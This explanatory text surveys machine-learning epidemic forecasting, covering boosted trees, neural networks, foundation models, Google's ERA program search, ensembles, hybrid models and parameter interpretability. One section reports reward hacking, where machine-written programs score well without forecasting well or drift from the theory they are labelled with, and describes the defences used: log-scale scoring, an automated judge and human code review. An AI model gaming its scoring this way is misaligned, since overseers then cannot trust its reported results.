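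## How machine-learning models forecast, from boosted trees to programs written by AI

The fitted numbers in a machine-learning model don't represent an infectious period or the share of infections that are reported, so an antibody survey can't show that one of them is wrong. Users have to judge the model by its forecasts and by whatever part of the calculation they can follow. They can follow more of it with some methods than with others.

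### Boosted trees

Flusion, the top-ranked model in CDC's 2023–24 flu forecasting season, relies mainly on gradient-boosted decision trees (Ray, Wang and colleagues, *Flusion*, 2024). A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether admissions rose last week, and each path through the questions ends in a number. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

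Suppose the training data consist of only four past weeks, and for each one the model has to predict how much a state's admissions changed the following week. Its first guess is the average change, +5.

| Past week | Actual change | Error of first guess | Error after tree 1 | Error after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising, before Christmas | +40 | +35 | +10 | 0 |
| Rising, after Christmas | +20 | +15 | −10 | 0 |
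| Falling, before Christmas | −10 | −15 | +10 | 0 |
| Falling, after Christmas | −30 | −35 | −10 | 0 |

The first tree adds 25 if admissions were rising and subtracts 25 if they weren't. The second adds or subtracts 10, depending on whether Christmas was still to come. The two trees now reproduce the past perfectly, which should worry the modeller, because trees can fit chance patterns as easily as real ones. In practice, the software applies only a fraction of each correction, often a tenth, and uses many more trees.

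Flusion's main component has 114 inputs, or *features*, for each forecast. Sixty-five only identify the place. Another 39 describe the recent curve: the latest value, averages over the past few weeks, the slope and the curvature, and the same measures from one and two weeks earlier. The last ten cover the data source, the type of area, its population, the week of the season, the time from Christmas and how many weeks ahead the forecast is. The trees learn from all states together, using hospital admissions and two older measures of flu. But the features for a state describe only that state, so a surge in New York this week has no effect on this week's forecast for New Jersey.

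To produce ranges, Ray and colleagues fit separate sets of trees for each of the 23 quantiles that the hub requires. For the quantile at level α, training minimises the *quantile loss*, where *q* is the forecast and *z* the outcome:

$$QS_\alpha(q,z) = \alpha\max(z-q,\,0) + (1-\alpha)\max(q-z,\,0)$$

At α = 0.9, a forecast that is 10 admissions too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. Raising the forecast by one admission reduces the loss by 0.9 when the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 when the outcome is lower. These effects balance when the outcome is higher 10% of the time, which is what a 90% quantile means. The WIS is twice the average of these losses over all 23 levels, so the trees train on almost the same score the hub uses to judge them, though on a transformed scale.

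A person can trace one tree's prediction by hand, but Ray and colleagues used far too many trees for that. They fitted each of the 23 quantiles 100 times, each time on a random 70% of the past seasons, and took the median of the results. They used a program called LightGBM with its default settings, which allow 100 trees per fit, so the 23 quantiles involve up to 230,000 trees. They could still measure which features mattered most, and the current level of flu ranked high. Because that level may be a poor guide in an unusually severe or mild season, they added a second boosted model without it. Knowing which features mattered helped them improve the system, but it doesn't show how the trees produce a particular number.

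### Recurrent networks and transformers

With boosted trees, a person has to decide that slope and curvature are worth calculating. A neural network can work from the raw series and construct its own features during training. A *recurrent network* processes the series one week at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called the hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the new week's data, *h<sub>t−1</sub>* is the state from the week before, and training sets the numbers in *W*, *U* and *b*. The tanh function maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. A last step converts the final state into a forecast, or into 23 quantiles if the network trains on the quantile loss. With 64 entries in the hidden state, *U* alone contains 4,096 numbers. One entry might be high when admissions are accelerating, but most need not match any quantity epidemiologists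 have named, because training adjusts the network only to reduce forecast error.

A *transformer* processes all the weeks together. It computes three lists of numbers for each week: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the latest week's query with every week's key, and averages the values with more weight on the closer matches:

$$\text{output} = \sum_s w_s v_s, \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_r e^{\,q \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

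where *d* is the length of the lists. If this week resembles the third week of last winter's climb, that week might receive a weight of 0.6, with all the others sharing 0.4. A modeller can print these weights, and they look like an explanation. But the values they multiply have no more meaning than the entries of a hidden state. The network also repeats the step in many layers, and after the first layer each "week" is already a mixture of several.

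Rodríguez and colleagues describe neural networks that add search trends or social media posts to the case counts, and others that match the current season to similar past ones. Some link places by geography and travel, so a surge in New York can affect the forecast for New Jersey. Their comparison of methods lists explainability as a main gap for every type of deep-learning model and as a strength of mechanistic and linear models.

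### Time-series foundation models

An agency has to train any of these models before using it, but a *foundation model* comes already trained. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2 are transformers trained on large collections of time series, such as web traffic and electricity demand, along with artificial series. During this *pretraining*, the software cuts a series into short segments, hides what comes next, has the network predict it, and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error. The network gradually learns patterns that recur across many kinds of data, such as yearly cycles and trends that level off.

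To forecast flu, the department enters its recent admissions, and the model returns quantiles for the coming weeks. None of the model's fitted numbers change, so the state's history serves only as input. Chronos-2 can also take related series, such as admissions in neighbouring states.

Rodríguez and colleagues value transfer from other data for forecasting new diseases, which have little history. But a pretrained transformer is opaque, and nobody can tell which of the pretraining series shaped a forecast. The model may extend a December rise in admissions partly because shop sales or web searches rise in December, and a user cannot check whether it did. Pretraining also makes these models hard to test on past data, because a test on an old flu season is fair only if the pretraining data excluded that season. Aygün and colleagues mention that test data had leaked so widely into the pretraining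 of foundation models that one general forecasting benchmark had to redefine "zero-shot", its term for forecasting a series without training on it.

### Language models that use text

A forecasting model whose only input is case counts will not reflect the end of a mask rule until the counts change. PandemicLLM, from researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, adds the text of health policies and genomic data on variants to the usual case series and facts about each state. According to Welsh, in *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk*, it treats forecasting as a problem of reasoning over text, and its developers tested it retrospectively on 19 months of COVID-19 across the US states. Numerical series must be converted before a language model can process them. *EpiLLM* (2025) converts epidemic data from many places at once into tokens, the units in which language models handle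 text.

When a model takes text as input, an official can change the wording of a policy and see whether the forecast changes. This shows how the model responds, but the epidemic may respond differently. A language model can also explain its forecast in plain English, but the explanation is a separate output and may not describe the calculation that produced the forecast. In some systems, the forecast depends on more than the model and the current data. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model's fitted parameters fixed and stores the outcomes of earlier forecasts in a memory, so anyone retracing a forecast needs to know what the memory contained that week.

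Other systems give the language model a smaller role and leave the forecast itself to another component. In *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025), a language model condenses school calendars, weather and reports into a single transmission signal for hand, foot and mouth disease, and a separate component makes the forecast. A health official can inspect that signal and question whether the start of term justified it. *EpiGuard* (2026) uses a language model to assess evidence and choose from a pool of forecasting models. Leaving the numerical forecast to another component may be sensible, because Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models gave worse forecast ranges for series with the explosive growth typical of epidemics.

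### How ERA writes a forecasting program

A language model can also write the forecasting program, which a department can then run every week without consulting the language model again, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Google's system for this, which Aygün and colleagues call Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), works in a loop:

1. Researchers write a prompt containing the task, the data and the scoring rule, which for COVID-19 admissions is the WIS. They can add an idea from the literature.
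2. The language model writes a program in Python.
3. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs the program on past data and computes its score.
4. ERA adds the program to a tree, as a branch of the program it came from, and selects one program in the tree to develop further.
5. The language model receives that program's code, score and output logs, and writes a new version, which goes back to step 3.

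Always selecting the best program would soon lead to a dead end, where small changes no longer help. ERA instead selects the program with the highest value of

$$\text{rank} + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V}$$

The rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, and *n* is the number of programs in the tree. *V* is the number of visits to a program, including one for each of its descendants, and *N* is the sum of *V* over all programs in the tree. Suppose there are 100 programs and *N* is 900. The best program has a *V* of 29, so its value is 1 + 0.01 × 30/30 = 1.01. Another program has a rank of 0.95 and a *V* of 1, so its value is 0.95 + 0.01 × 30/2 = 1.10. ERA develops the second program, which has the higher value. It keeps the first and can return to it hundreds of steps later.

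For COVID-19, Aygün and colleagues let each search run to 2,000 programs, although scores in their experiments generally stopped improving after 300 to 1,000. They also had ERA rebuild eight COVID-19 hub models using only the models' short public descriptions. One description was essentially a six-week autoregressive model on the fourth root of the data, with coefficients shared across locations.

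They then combined these models in pairs. For each pair, a language model explained how the two programs differed, and ERA began a new search with that explanation and an instruction to combine the best of both. One successful hybrid joined a renewal-equation model to an autoregressive one. Another started from the historical average for the time of year and used boosted trees to predict short-term deviations from it.

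In this first study, ERA selected one program for each forecasting period based on its score over the preceding six weeks. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, attribute almost all of ERA's apparent lead over CDC's ensemble to the use of revised data. For real-time forecasts of flu, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) in 2025–26, the Google team combined several machine-written models into an ensemble instead of selecting one. That version matched or beat CDC's ensembles, according to Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*.

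### Reward hacking and the automated judge

A search that selects programs by their scores can choose one that scores well without forecasting well. If 2,000 programs are tested on the same six weeks, the one with the best score may just happen to fit those weeks, which is the overfitting that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns of. A program can also get a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which is called *reward hacking*.

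Martinson and colleagues report, from retrospective experiments, that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevents reward hacking. Logarithms probably help because they keep large states from dominating the average, as they do in CDC's scoring. On the ordinary scale, a program could score well by fitting only a few large states closely. The public leaderboard that includes Google's flu forecasts also uses log-transformed values, according to Google Research (2026), so training and evaluation now use much the same measure.

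A program's score can also improve as it drifts from the theory it is supposed to implement. Suppose researchers ask for a renewal-equation model, and the search produces a program that forecasts better by calculating Rt, giving it almost no influence and basing nearly all of the forecast on last year's average. The code would still contain a variable called Rt, and an official might quote it in a briefing. In the first ERA study, people checked for this by reading the code of every hybrid to confirm that it used relevant parts of both parents. Martinson and colleagues added an automated judge to the search loop to keep programs faithful to the theory's structure.

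Such a judge makes it more likely that a program labelled "renewal equation" contains a working one. But even a program that follows the theory exactly, whether written by AI or a person, can produce an estimate of Rt that the data barely constrain. A human must also still examine the code to guard against unmerited scores, as the Google team itself writes in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that *Nature* published with the ERA paper.

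### Whether readable code can be a black box

Referees in the same file disagreed about how much that examination can achieve. One praised ERA for producing code that experts can generally interpret and verify, unlike many black-box systems. Another objected that the programs "remain difficult to understand and validate" even though people can inspect them, and that they may come without any argument for why they are correct. The Google team answered that each result is like a notebook a student might present at a lab meeting, in which every line can be tested, and that language models are good at explaining complicated code.

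Whether a program's code explains its forecasts depends on what the program does. The six-week autoregressive model is fully readable, because a patient person could compute its forecast by hand. A program that trains boosted trees may be just as short and clear, but its code describes how to build the trees, which then produce the forecast. On the general forecasting benchmark, where ERA could use any standard software library, Aygün and colleagues found that its solutions converged strongly on gradient boosting and on models with several components. Reading such a program is valuable because it can reveal errors such as the use of future data, but the fitted model is as opaque as Flusion's.

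Even when a program has no hidden trees, the reader may not be able to tell why it is the way it is. Using only basic libraries, ERA also wrote a general forecasting program that adds up a base level, a trend, a seasonal pattern, holiday effects and a correction for recent errors. Each part is easy to understand. One setting controls how quickly the trend flattens out, and another controls how quickly the correction fades. The search chose their values because they scored well, whereas a mechanistic modeller can defend a five-day infectious period with swab results. An official can't tell from the code whether the settings will still suit a pandemic year.

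ERA selected a new program for each forecasting period in the retrospective COVID-19 study, so a department that had spent two weeks working through one program might find that it had been replaced. Readable code written by AI is easier to audit than a neural network, and a department should prefer it if the forecasts are equally good. But the code is transparent only if someone has time to read it and the forecast doesn't depend on a fitted component that nobody can follow.

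### How ensembles combine forecasts

Many official forecasts come from an ensemble, and combining models makes a forecast harder to interpret even when each model is simple. Suppose three models forecast next week's admissions in one state. Two are the transmission models from the previous section, with infectious periods of five and ten days, and the third is autoregressive.

| | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | R0 |
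|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day model | 80 | 120 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Ten-day model | 90 | 110 | 170 | 2.0 |
| Autoregressive model | 60 | 100 | 160 | none |
| **Median ensemble** | **80** | **110** | **160** | **none** |

The ensemble takes the middle value in each column of quantiles. Its lower end comes from the five-day model, its centre from the ten-day model and its upper end from the autoregressive model, though the order may be different next week. The ensemble has no R0, and the average of the two available values, 1.75, would describe an epidemic that none of the models simulated. If the department asks what a 40% cut in contacts would do, the five-day model gives a reproduction number of 0.9 and the ten-day model gives 1.2, while the autoregressive model cannot provide one. All three models are readable, but no single set of parameters produces the ensemble's range of 80 to 160.

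Other ways of combining forecasts have the same limitation. Flusion takes the mean of its members' quantiles, which in this example would give 77, 110 and 160. The mean uses every forecast, but one extreme forecast can shift it a lot. If the autoregressive model's upper value were 1,000 instead of 160, the mean upper value would rise to 440, while the median would rise only to 170.

A *linear pool* mixes the models' probability distributions, as if picking a model at random and then drawing a value from its forecast. The choice between pooling and averaging quantiles matters when models disagree. If one model gives a range of 90 to 110 and another gives 190 to 210, averaging the quantiles gives 140 to 160, a range to which both models assign very low probability. A pool gives a range from about 90 to 210, which preserves the disagreement. CDC's hub produced both types of ensemble in 2023–24,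 and Ray and colleagues found that they performed very similarly, though the pool was slightly better calibrated.

Combining models helps because their errors partly cancel, which happens only if the errors differ. If three models each have a typical error of 30 admissions and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is about 17. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 28, hardly better than one model. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines these correlations in COVID-19 models and argues for building ensembles from models that err in different ways. A modeller following that advice might include a less accurate model if its errors differ from the others'. This is sensible for accuracy, but the ensemble's members may then represent incompatible accounts of the epidemic.

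Some individual models are themselves combinations of models. Among those that CDC (2026) plotted beside its flu ensemble in February were Flusion, which combines two boosted models with an autoregressive one, and Google's entry, which combines programs written by AI. An official who wants to know why the national range is so wide can still compare the separate forecasts to see which models disagree. To find out why they disagree, the official has to examine the models themselves, only some of which have parameters to compare.

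## Models that combine transmission equations with machine learning

A hybrid joins transmission equations and machine learning in one model, whereas an ensemble keeps its models separate. Developers hope a hybrid will have the accuracy of a neural network and still include a transmission rate that officials can question. They can train a network with a penalty for violating the equations, place a network inside the equations, or train a network on outbreaks simulated with the equations.

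### Penalising a network for breaking the equations

A *physics-informed neural network* takes a date as input and returns the number of people in each compartment on that date. During training, the software repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. On each date with a report, it measures the distance between the network's curve and the reported figure.
2. On a denser set of dates, which can extend beyond the last report, it calculates the slope of each curve and compares it with the slope the equations require.
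3. It adds the two kinds of error together to get the *loss*.
4. It adjusts the numbers in the network, along with any unknown rates in the equations, to reduce the loss.

For the infectious group in the basic model, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat I(t_i)-y_i\big)^2}_{\text{data misfit}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{d\hat I}{dt}(t_j)-\frac{\beta \hat S(t_j)\hat I(t_j)}{N}+\gamma \hat I(t_j)\right)^2}_{\text{equation misfit}}$$

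Here *Î* and *Ŝ* are the network's curves, *y* is the reported figure, and the modeller chooses the weight α. The equation misfit also includes similar terms for the susceptible and recovered groups.

In the city from the earlier examples, the transmission rate is 0.3 and the recovery rate is 0.2. If the network's curve on some day stands at 2,000 infectious people and is rising by 260 a day, while the reported figure is 2,100, the data misfit is 100 before squaring. The equations require a rise of about 200 a day, so the equation misfit is about 60 before squaring. With α at zero, the network would fit only the reports, and nothing would constrain its curves after the reports end. A very large α would force the curves to satisfy the equations, so the network would just be a way of solving a mechanistic model.

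After the last report there are no data to fit, so only the penalty for violating the equations shapes the curve. The network's freedom to depart from the equations therefore helps it fit the past more than it helps it forecast. The penalty also does not resolve poor identifiability, because the five-day and ten-day versions of the city's epidemic both match the early counts, and each satisfies its own equations perfectly.

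### The same equations with and without a network

Martina Rama and colleagues built two forecasting systems around the same equations to find out what the neural network adds. Their paper, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, uses an SEIR model that includes deaths and 16 age groups. Both systems fix the latent period at 3.7 days and the infectious period at 2.5 days. Each week, both estimate R0 from the data so far and forecast the next four weeks.

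The mechanistic system simulates the epidemic with random draws and keeps the parameter sets whose simulations come closest to the reports. For the other system, Rama and colleagues trained a neural network once, on numerical solutions of the equations for 1,089 combinations of R0 and the delay in reporting deaths. Training penalized departures from the equations with a weight of 100. A Bayesian fit then uses the network as a fast substitute for solving the equations and finds the inputs that best match the reports.

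Both systems were tested on two simulated epidemics with noisy counts and on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The relative weighted interval score (WIS) compares each system with a baseline similar to the CDC's.

| | Simulated, R0 = 1.5 | Simulated, R0 = 2.0 | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative WIS, network | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.63 |
| Relative WIS, mechanistic | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.88 |
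| Coverage of 90% range, network | 55% | 32% | 39% |
| Coverage of 90% range, mechanistic | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Coverage of 90% range, baseline | 58% | 59% | 79% |

Both systems contain the equations that generated the simulated epidemics, so it is no surprise that both did far better than the baseline. The mechanistic system was slightly more accurate. The network's ranges were much too narrow because they reflected only uncertainty about the parameters, whereas the mechanistic system's ranges also included chance in who infects whom. When Rama and colleagues fitted the network system to the whole of the faster epidemic, its estimate of R0 was only 1.1% off, but its 90% interval did not include the true value.

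In London, both systems did worse than the baseline. Neither accounted for the lockdown or used data on people's movements. Around the peak, their forecasts were about twice the actual deaths one week ahead, and four to seven times the actual deaths three or four weeks ahead. Coverage was low mainly because the forecast ranges were in the wrong place. The network system had about a third less error overall, although the two systems had similar errors one week ahead.

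Rama and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because a network can follow an epidemic that departs from the equations. That seems doubtful for this design, because the network was fixed before it was applied to any London data, and the weekly fit could change only R0, the reporting delay and the starting date. Other differences between the two systems could also explain the gap. They used different measures of fit to past deaths, and one spread the reporting delay over many days while the other used a single fixed delay. Using only the last five weeks of data cut the network system's errors by 5–16% and raised its coverage to 62%, but hardly affected the mechanistic system. Even then, the network system's errors were more than twice the baseline's. The result comes from one wave in one city, so it is weak evidence for adding a network. It is stronger evidence that adding a network doesn't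 compensate for equations that omit a lockdown.

### Placing a network inside the equations

A modeller can also keep the equations and let a network supply a term nobody knows, usually a transmission rate that changes over time:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta_\theta(t)\, S I}{N} - \gamma I$$

The network, with parameters θ, produces a transmission rate for each day. A solver runs the equations with those rates, and the software compares the resulting curve with the reports. The software then works backwards through the solver to calculate how each parameter affected the error, and adjusts them all. If the city's restrictions cut the transmission rate from 0.30 to 0.18, the network can reproduce the drop without being given the date of the restrictions. But a forecast also needs rates for the coming weeks, and a good fit to past reports doesn't guarantee that those rates will be sensible.

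Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, show that such combinations often fail. They first trained a neural network that computes every rate of change without epidemic equations, using data on all three compartments from the first fifth of a simulated epidemic. The network fitted that fifth almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest. Training a related design to run backwards as well as forwards in time didn't help.

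Su and colleagues trained a neural network with the transmission equations in its loss function. Its forecasts of simulated epidemics were accurate when immunity lasted, even if it had only infection counts. Under the SIRS model, in which recovered people gradually become susceptible again, the forecasts were accurate when the network had data on every compartment, but not when it had only infection counts. A network that supplied the rates inside the SIRS equations forecast these simulations accurately from infection counts alone, but failed on several seasons of real data on flu-like illness.

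Two conditions make a model's rates hard to estimate, and each makes the other worse. Surveillance covers only some of the model's compartments, so many different epidemic histories could produce the same counts. The rates also change over time. If three rates can differ every week for three years, there are 468 unknown values and only 156 weekly counts to determine them. If the estimated transmission rate is wrong, the estimated number of susceptible people will be wrong too, and that distorts the next estimate of the rate.

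Their own model, EpiNode, narrows the choice by giving the network more structured input:

1. It splits the infection curve into a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder.
2. It extends these past the last observation by simple rules. The trend continues in a straight line, the last seasonal cycle repeats, and the remainder stays at its average.
3. Each part drives a small network of its own, and a further network merges the results into rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity. EpiNode forces each rate into a range set in advance.
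4. The SIRS equations turn those rates into a forecast of infections.

The second step matters a great deal because many of EpiNode's assumptions about next winter come from repeating the last cycle, which is also how a simple seasonal statistical model works.

Su and colleagues compared the models by root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a model's forecast errors, so lower is better. The SEIRS data in the table come from a simulated disease with a latent period, which EpiNode's equations leave out. The real data are for flu-like illness in the south-eastern United States.

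| | Simulated SIRS, changing rates | Simulated SEIRS | Real flu-like illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiNode | 0.0195 | 0.0041 | 0.0093 |
| Network with SIRS equations in the loss | 0.0247 | 0.0295 | 0.0302 |
| Recurrent network | 0.1310 | 0.0815 | 0.0224 |
| Autoregressive statistical model | 0.8179 | 0.0146 | 0.0216 |

On the real data, EpiNode's error was less than half the next best model's 0.0209. It also predicted the peak in the right week on average, while several other models were 28 weeks late. The network with equations in its loss function came second on simulated data with changing rates but did worse than the plain statistical model on real data, so success in simulations was a poor guide to real-world performance.

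The comparison somewhat favours EpiNode, because Su and colleagues tuned its decomposition for each dataset but ran the rival models with default settings. EpiNode also gives a single curve with no range, so its coverage can't be calculated and a hospital couldn't use it to judge how bad the winter might get. In two of the ten US regions, covering parts of the Midwest and the Northwest, the size of the peaks changed abruptly and EpiNode underestimated the surge. A model that repeats the last cycle would probably forecast such changes poorly.

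### Training a network on simulated outbreaks

Both of these designs commit the modeller to one set of equations. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation as Supervision*, use many sets, and only to produce training data:

1. A simulator picks a disease at random, with or without a latent period, infections without symptoms, waning immunity and so on. It also picks the rates, and the dates on which transmission changes.
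2. It runs the outbreak, then hides some cases, delays others and adds noise, to imitate surveillance.
3. A network trains on millions of such outbreaks, predicting the later part of each from the earlier part.
4. Users give the finished network a real series, with no further training.

No equation constrains the network's forecast at the last step. If a real outbreak behaves like a mixture of several simulated diseases, the network can therefore forecast an outcome between those diseases.

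Mantis, a foundation model from the same group (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025), was trained on more than 400 million simulated days of outbreaks, or over a million years. The simulations cover diseases that spread between people, through insects and through the environment. The model accepts up to 112 weeks of past data and returns its forecasts as quantiles.

In forecasts of deaths by state early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Mantis had a relative WIS of 0.63, against 0.61 for CDC's ensemble, and its 95% ranges covered 91% of outcomes. Its median forecasts were very slightly more accurate than the ensemble's. That is impressive for one model trained without real data. But the hub's teams were forecasting a new disease as it happened, while the Mantis team built its simulator years later, knowing how the pandemic had gone, and designed it to include "COVID-like pandemic dynamics".

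Dudley and colleagues also report that Mantis had a lower relative error eight weeks ahead than any hub model had at four weeks. Relative error compares a model's error with that of carrying the last value forward, which gets less accurate with time, so a low ratio is easier to achieve at eight weeks than at four. Mantis's raw error at eight weeks was still smaller than the median hub model's at four. In one Brazilian state, Mantis accurately predicted the height of a dengue surge but placed it 18 weeks too early, so the forecast would have been of little use to a hospital.

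Several experiments suggest that much of these models' accuracy comes from training on varied simulations. When the group trained the Mantis network on real COVID-19 data alone, its error was 3.6 times as large. In the earlier study, a network trained only on simple SEIR epidemics with perfect reporting and no interventions projected exponential growth in places where lockdowns had already slowed the virus. *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025), which studies networks that give early warning of outbreaks, also attributes part of its model's success to a second, more diverse set of simulations.

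A varied simulator also gives some protection against wrong equations. Dudley and colleagues forecast dengue, which mosquitoes carry, using a network trained only on diseases that pass directly between people. Its error was 24% lower than a simple statistical method's and 57% lower than that of a physics-informed network that used SEIR equations and was trained on the dengue data. The physics-informed approach also did badly on early COVID-19 deaths, with more than twice the baseline's error, much as in London.

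But the network can learn only what the simulators contain. If they all exaggerate the effect of interventions, Mantis will too, as its developers acknowledge. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) describes a related model that learns a set of compartment-like building blocks and recombines them for each new outbreak. Mantis contributed forecasts to a local hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 season, and *Reservoir* (2026), a paper on the simulated training data, reports that health agencies in several countries use Mantis to track outbreaks.

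### What a learned transmission rate measures

Hybrids with a transmission rate look more interpretable than a plain network, since an official can plot the rate and ask why it fell in March. Whether the plot shows transmission depends on how the network arrived at it. Rearranging the equation for the infectious group gives

$$\beta(t) = \frac{N}{S(t)}\big(g(t)+\gamma\big)$$

where *g* is the daily growth rate of infections. As long as infections never fall faster than people recover, and some people remain susceptible, there is a transmission rate that reproduces any curve exactly. A flexible network can therefore fit the reports well even if the rest of the model is wrong, and the error ends up in the rate.

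Suppose the city's modeller assumes a recovery rate of 0.2, perfect reporting and no prior immunity. The table shows what the network would learn if one of these assumptions were false.

| What really happens | True transmission rate | Rate the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Infections grow by 5% a day, but for two weeks a testing campaign makes reports grow by 10% | 0.25 throughout | 0.30 during the campaign, then 0.25 |
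| Infections grow by 10% a day, and 30% of people are already immune | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| People recover at a rate of 0.1, and restrictions turn growth of 10% a day into a decline of 2% | 0.20, then 0.08 | 0.30, then 0.18 |

In the first row, an official would credit some measure with a 17% fall in transmission that never happened. In the last row, the restrictions cut transmission by 60%, but the plot shows a 40% cut. The forecast for next week might still be accurate in all three cases.

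EpiNode has problems of this kind. It starts every run with nobody immune, although many people carry some immunity to flu from earlier winters. For stability, it also averages the new state of the epidemic with the old one after each step, giving the old one a weight of a tenth. This makes every change a tenth smaller than the equations imply, so the learned rates would have to be about 11% higher to compensate. Su and colleagues write that on the mismatched simulations EpiNode's internal signals "absorb the residual structure". This helps explain why its forecasts stayed accurate for a disease with a latent period, which EpiNode doesn't represent, but it is also a reason to doubt that the learned rates measure the quantities they are named after.

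EpiNode's rates were tested directly on simulated data, where the true rates are known. The model had the complete infection series and the right equations. From one time step to the next, its estimated transmission rate moved in the correct direction 66.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for recovery and 41.3% for loss of immunity. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The transmission estimate therefore carries some information about transmission, though its direction is wrong a third of the time. The other two carry little or none. Because the test used infections rather than reports, it couldn't reveal the error in the table's first row.

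Su and colleagues also point out that the rates stay within realistic limits and that, on real flu data, transmission peaks in winter. Neither fact is much of a check on the model, because EpiNode forces the rates into those limits, and a rate calculated from a curve that climbs every winter will usually rise in winter too. *Position*, a 2026 paper on machine learning in science, likewise argues that accurate predictions don't show that a model has found the right mechanism.

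Mantis has no transmission rate to plot, so its developers offer a substitute called *back-to-simulation attribution*. The software finds the simulated outbreaks whose internal representations in the network are most similar to that of the real outbreak, and lists the parameters that generated them. For Michigan's COVID-19 deaths, the 50 closest simulations had a median population of 10.1 million, almost exactly the state's, and plausible rates of hospital admission and death. On its licensing page for Mantis, the University of Michigan says that each prediction "comes with an epidemiological rationale", but Dudley and colleagues warn that the retrieved simulations can misrepresent the mechanism.

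The group also trained a network to estimate R0 directly, which is possible because the true value is known for every simulated outbreak. From early case counts, the network estimated New York City's R0 at 6.14. A standard calculation from the growth rate gave 2.35, but later studies with fuller data found values above 5, so the network may well have been closer. However, Melikechi and colleagues' fits to the city's first two weeks showed that the counts determined the growth rate and almost nothing else. Most of the remaining information behind the network's estimate must therefore have come from the simulations. If most simulated outbreaks with such rapid growth had a high R0, the network would give a high R0. The simulator is in effect a Bayesian prior, and it is hard for an official to inspect because it is spread over millions of outbreaks.

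The outside checks on a mechanistic model's parameters, such as patient studies and contact surveys, apply equally to a learned transmission rate. Modellers can also simulate an epidemic with constant transmission in which the share of cases reported doubles halfway through, then train the hybrid on the simulated reports. If the learned rate jumps when reporting doubles, officials shouldn't use it to judge the effect of a lockdown.

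## What a decision maker can learn from parameters and from explanations

Suppose a model forecasts 180 flu admissions for next week, and an official asks why. With a mechanistic model, the modeller can point to a parameter, such as a reproduction number of 1.2. With a black-box model, the modeller usually runs a second program to estimate how much each input contributed to the forecast. An official can do more with a parameter than with a list of contributions, as long as the parameter measures what its name implies.

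### What a parameter allows

Suppose hospitals admitted 150 flu patients this week and each round of infection takes about a week. A simple renewal equation with an Rt of 1.2 then forecasts 150 × 1.2 = 180 admissions next week.

The official can check the Rt of 1.2 against evidence that the modeller didn't use. If the amount of flu virus in the city's wastewater has been flat for two weeks, Rt is probably closer to 1, and admissions may be rising because hospitals are testing more of their patients. A school doctor might also dispute the figure, arguing that Rt will fall to 1.0 once schools close, which would bring the forecast down to 150. Everyone would then know what the disagreement was about and which measurements could settle it.

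If only 150 patients arrive, the modeller can trace the error by checking whether transmission fell or some hospitals reported late. Rudin recounts a contrasting case from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google was showing air-quality ratings from a proprietary machine-learning model. The model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model was secret, nobody outside the company could work out what had gone wrong.

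A readable model also makes it easier to adjust its predictions for information it lacks. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects many don't know they need to. Similarly, a hospital planner who hears that a neighbouring emergency department is about to close can't easily tell how much of the effect a black-box forecast already includes.

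Parameters are useful in public health mainly because they can separate causes that call for different responses. In *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics*, Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) point out that cases may rise because immunity is waning, because people are behaving differently or because a new variant has arrived, and that each of these needs a different intervention. This is an argument about what decisions require, not evidence of how officials have used parameters. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, used a parameter publicly on 15 April 2020 to explain why Germany would lift its restrictions slowly. She told a press conference that hospitals would reach their limit in October if each infected person infected 1.1 others, in July at 1.2 and in June at 1.3. She justified the decision with the parameter, but that does not show that the parameter determined it.

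A decision maker can learn from a parameter only if the data can estimate it precisely, and even a readable formula can be wrong. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) distinguishes *interpretability*, whether people can read a method, from *mechanistic validity*, whether it captures the real process. One of its examples is the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that gets shorter as the heart speeds up, so doctors have to correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats, and Fridericia's uses the cube root. At 100 beats a minute, an interval of 330 milliseconds becomes 426 with Bazett's formula and 391 with Fridericia's, and such differences can determine whether a doctor withholds a drug. Both formulas are easy to follow, but a clinician may not know which one the machine uses.

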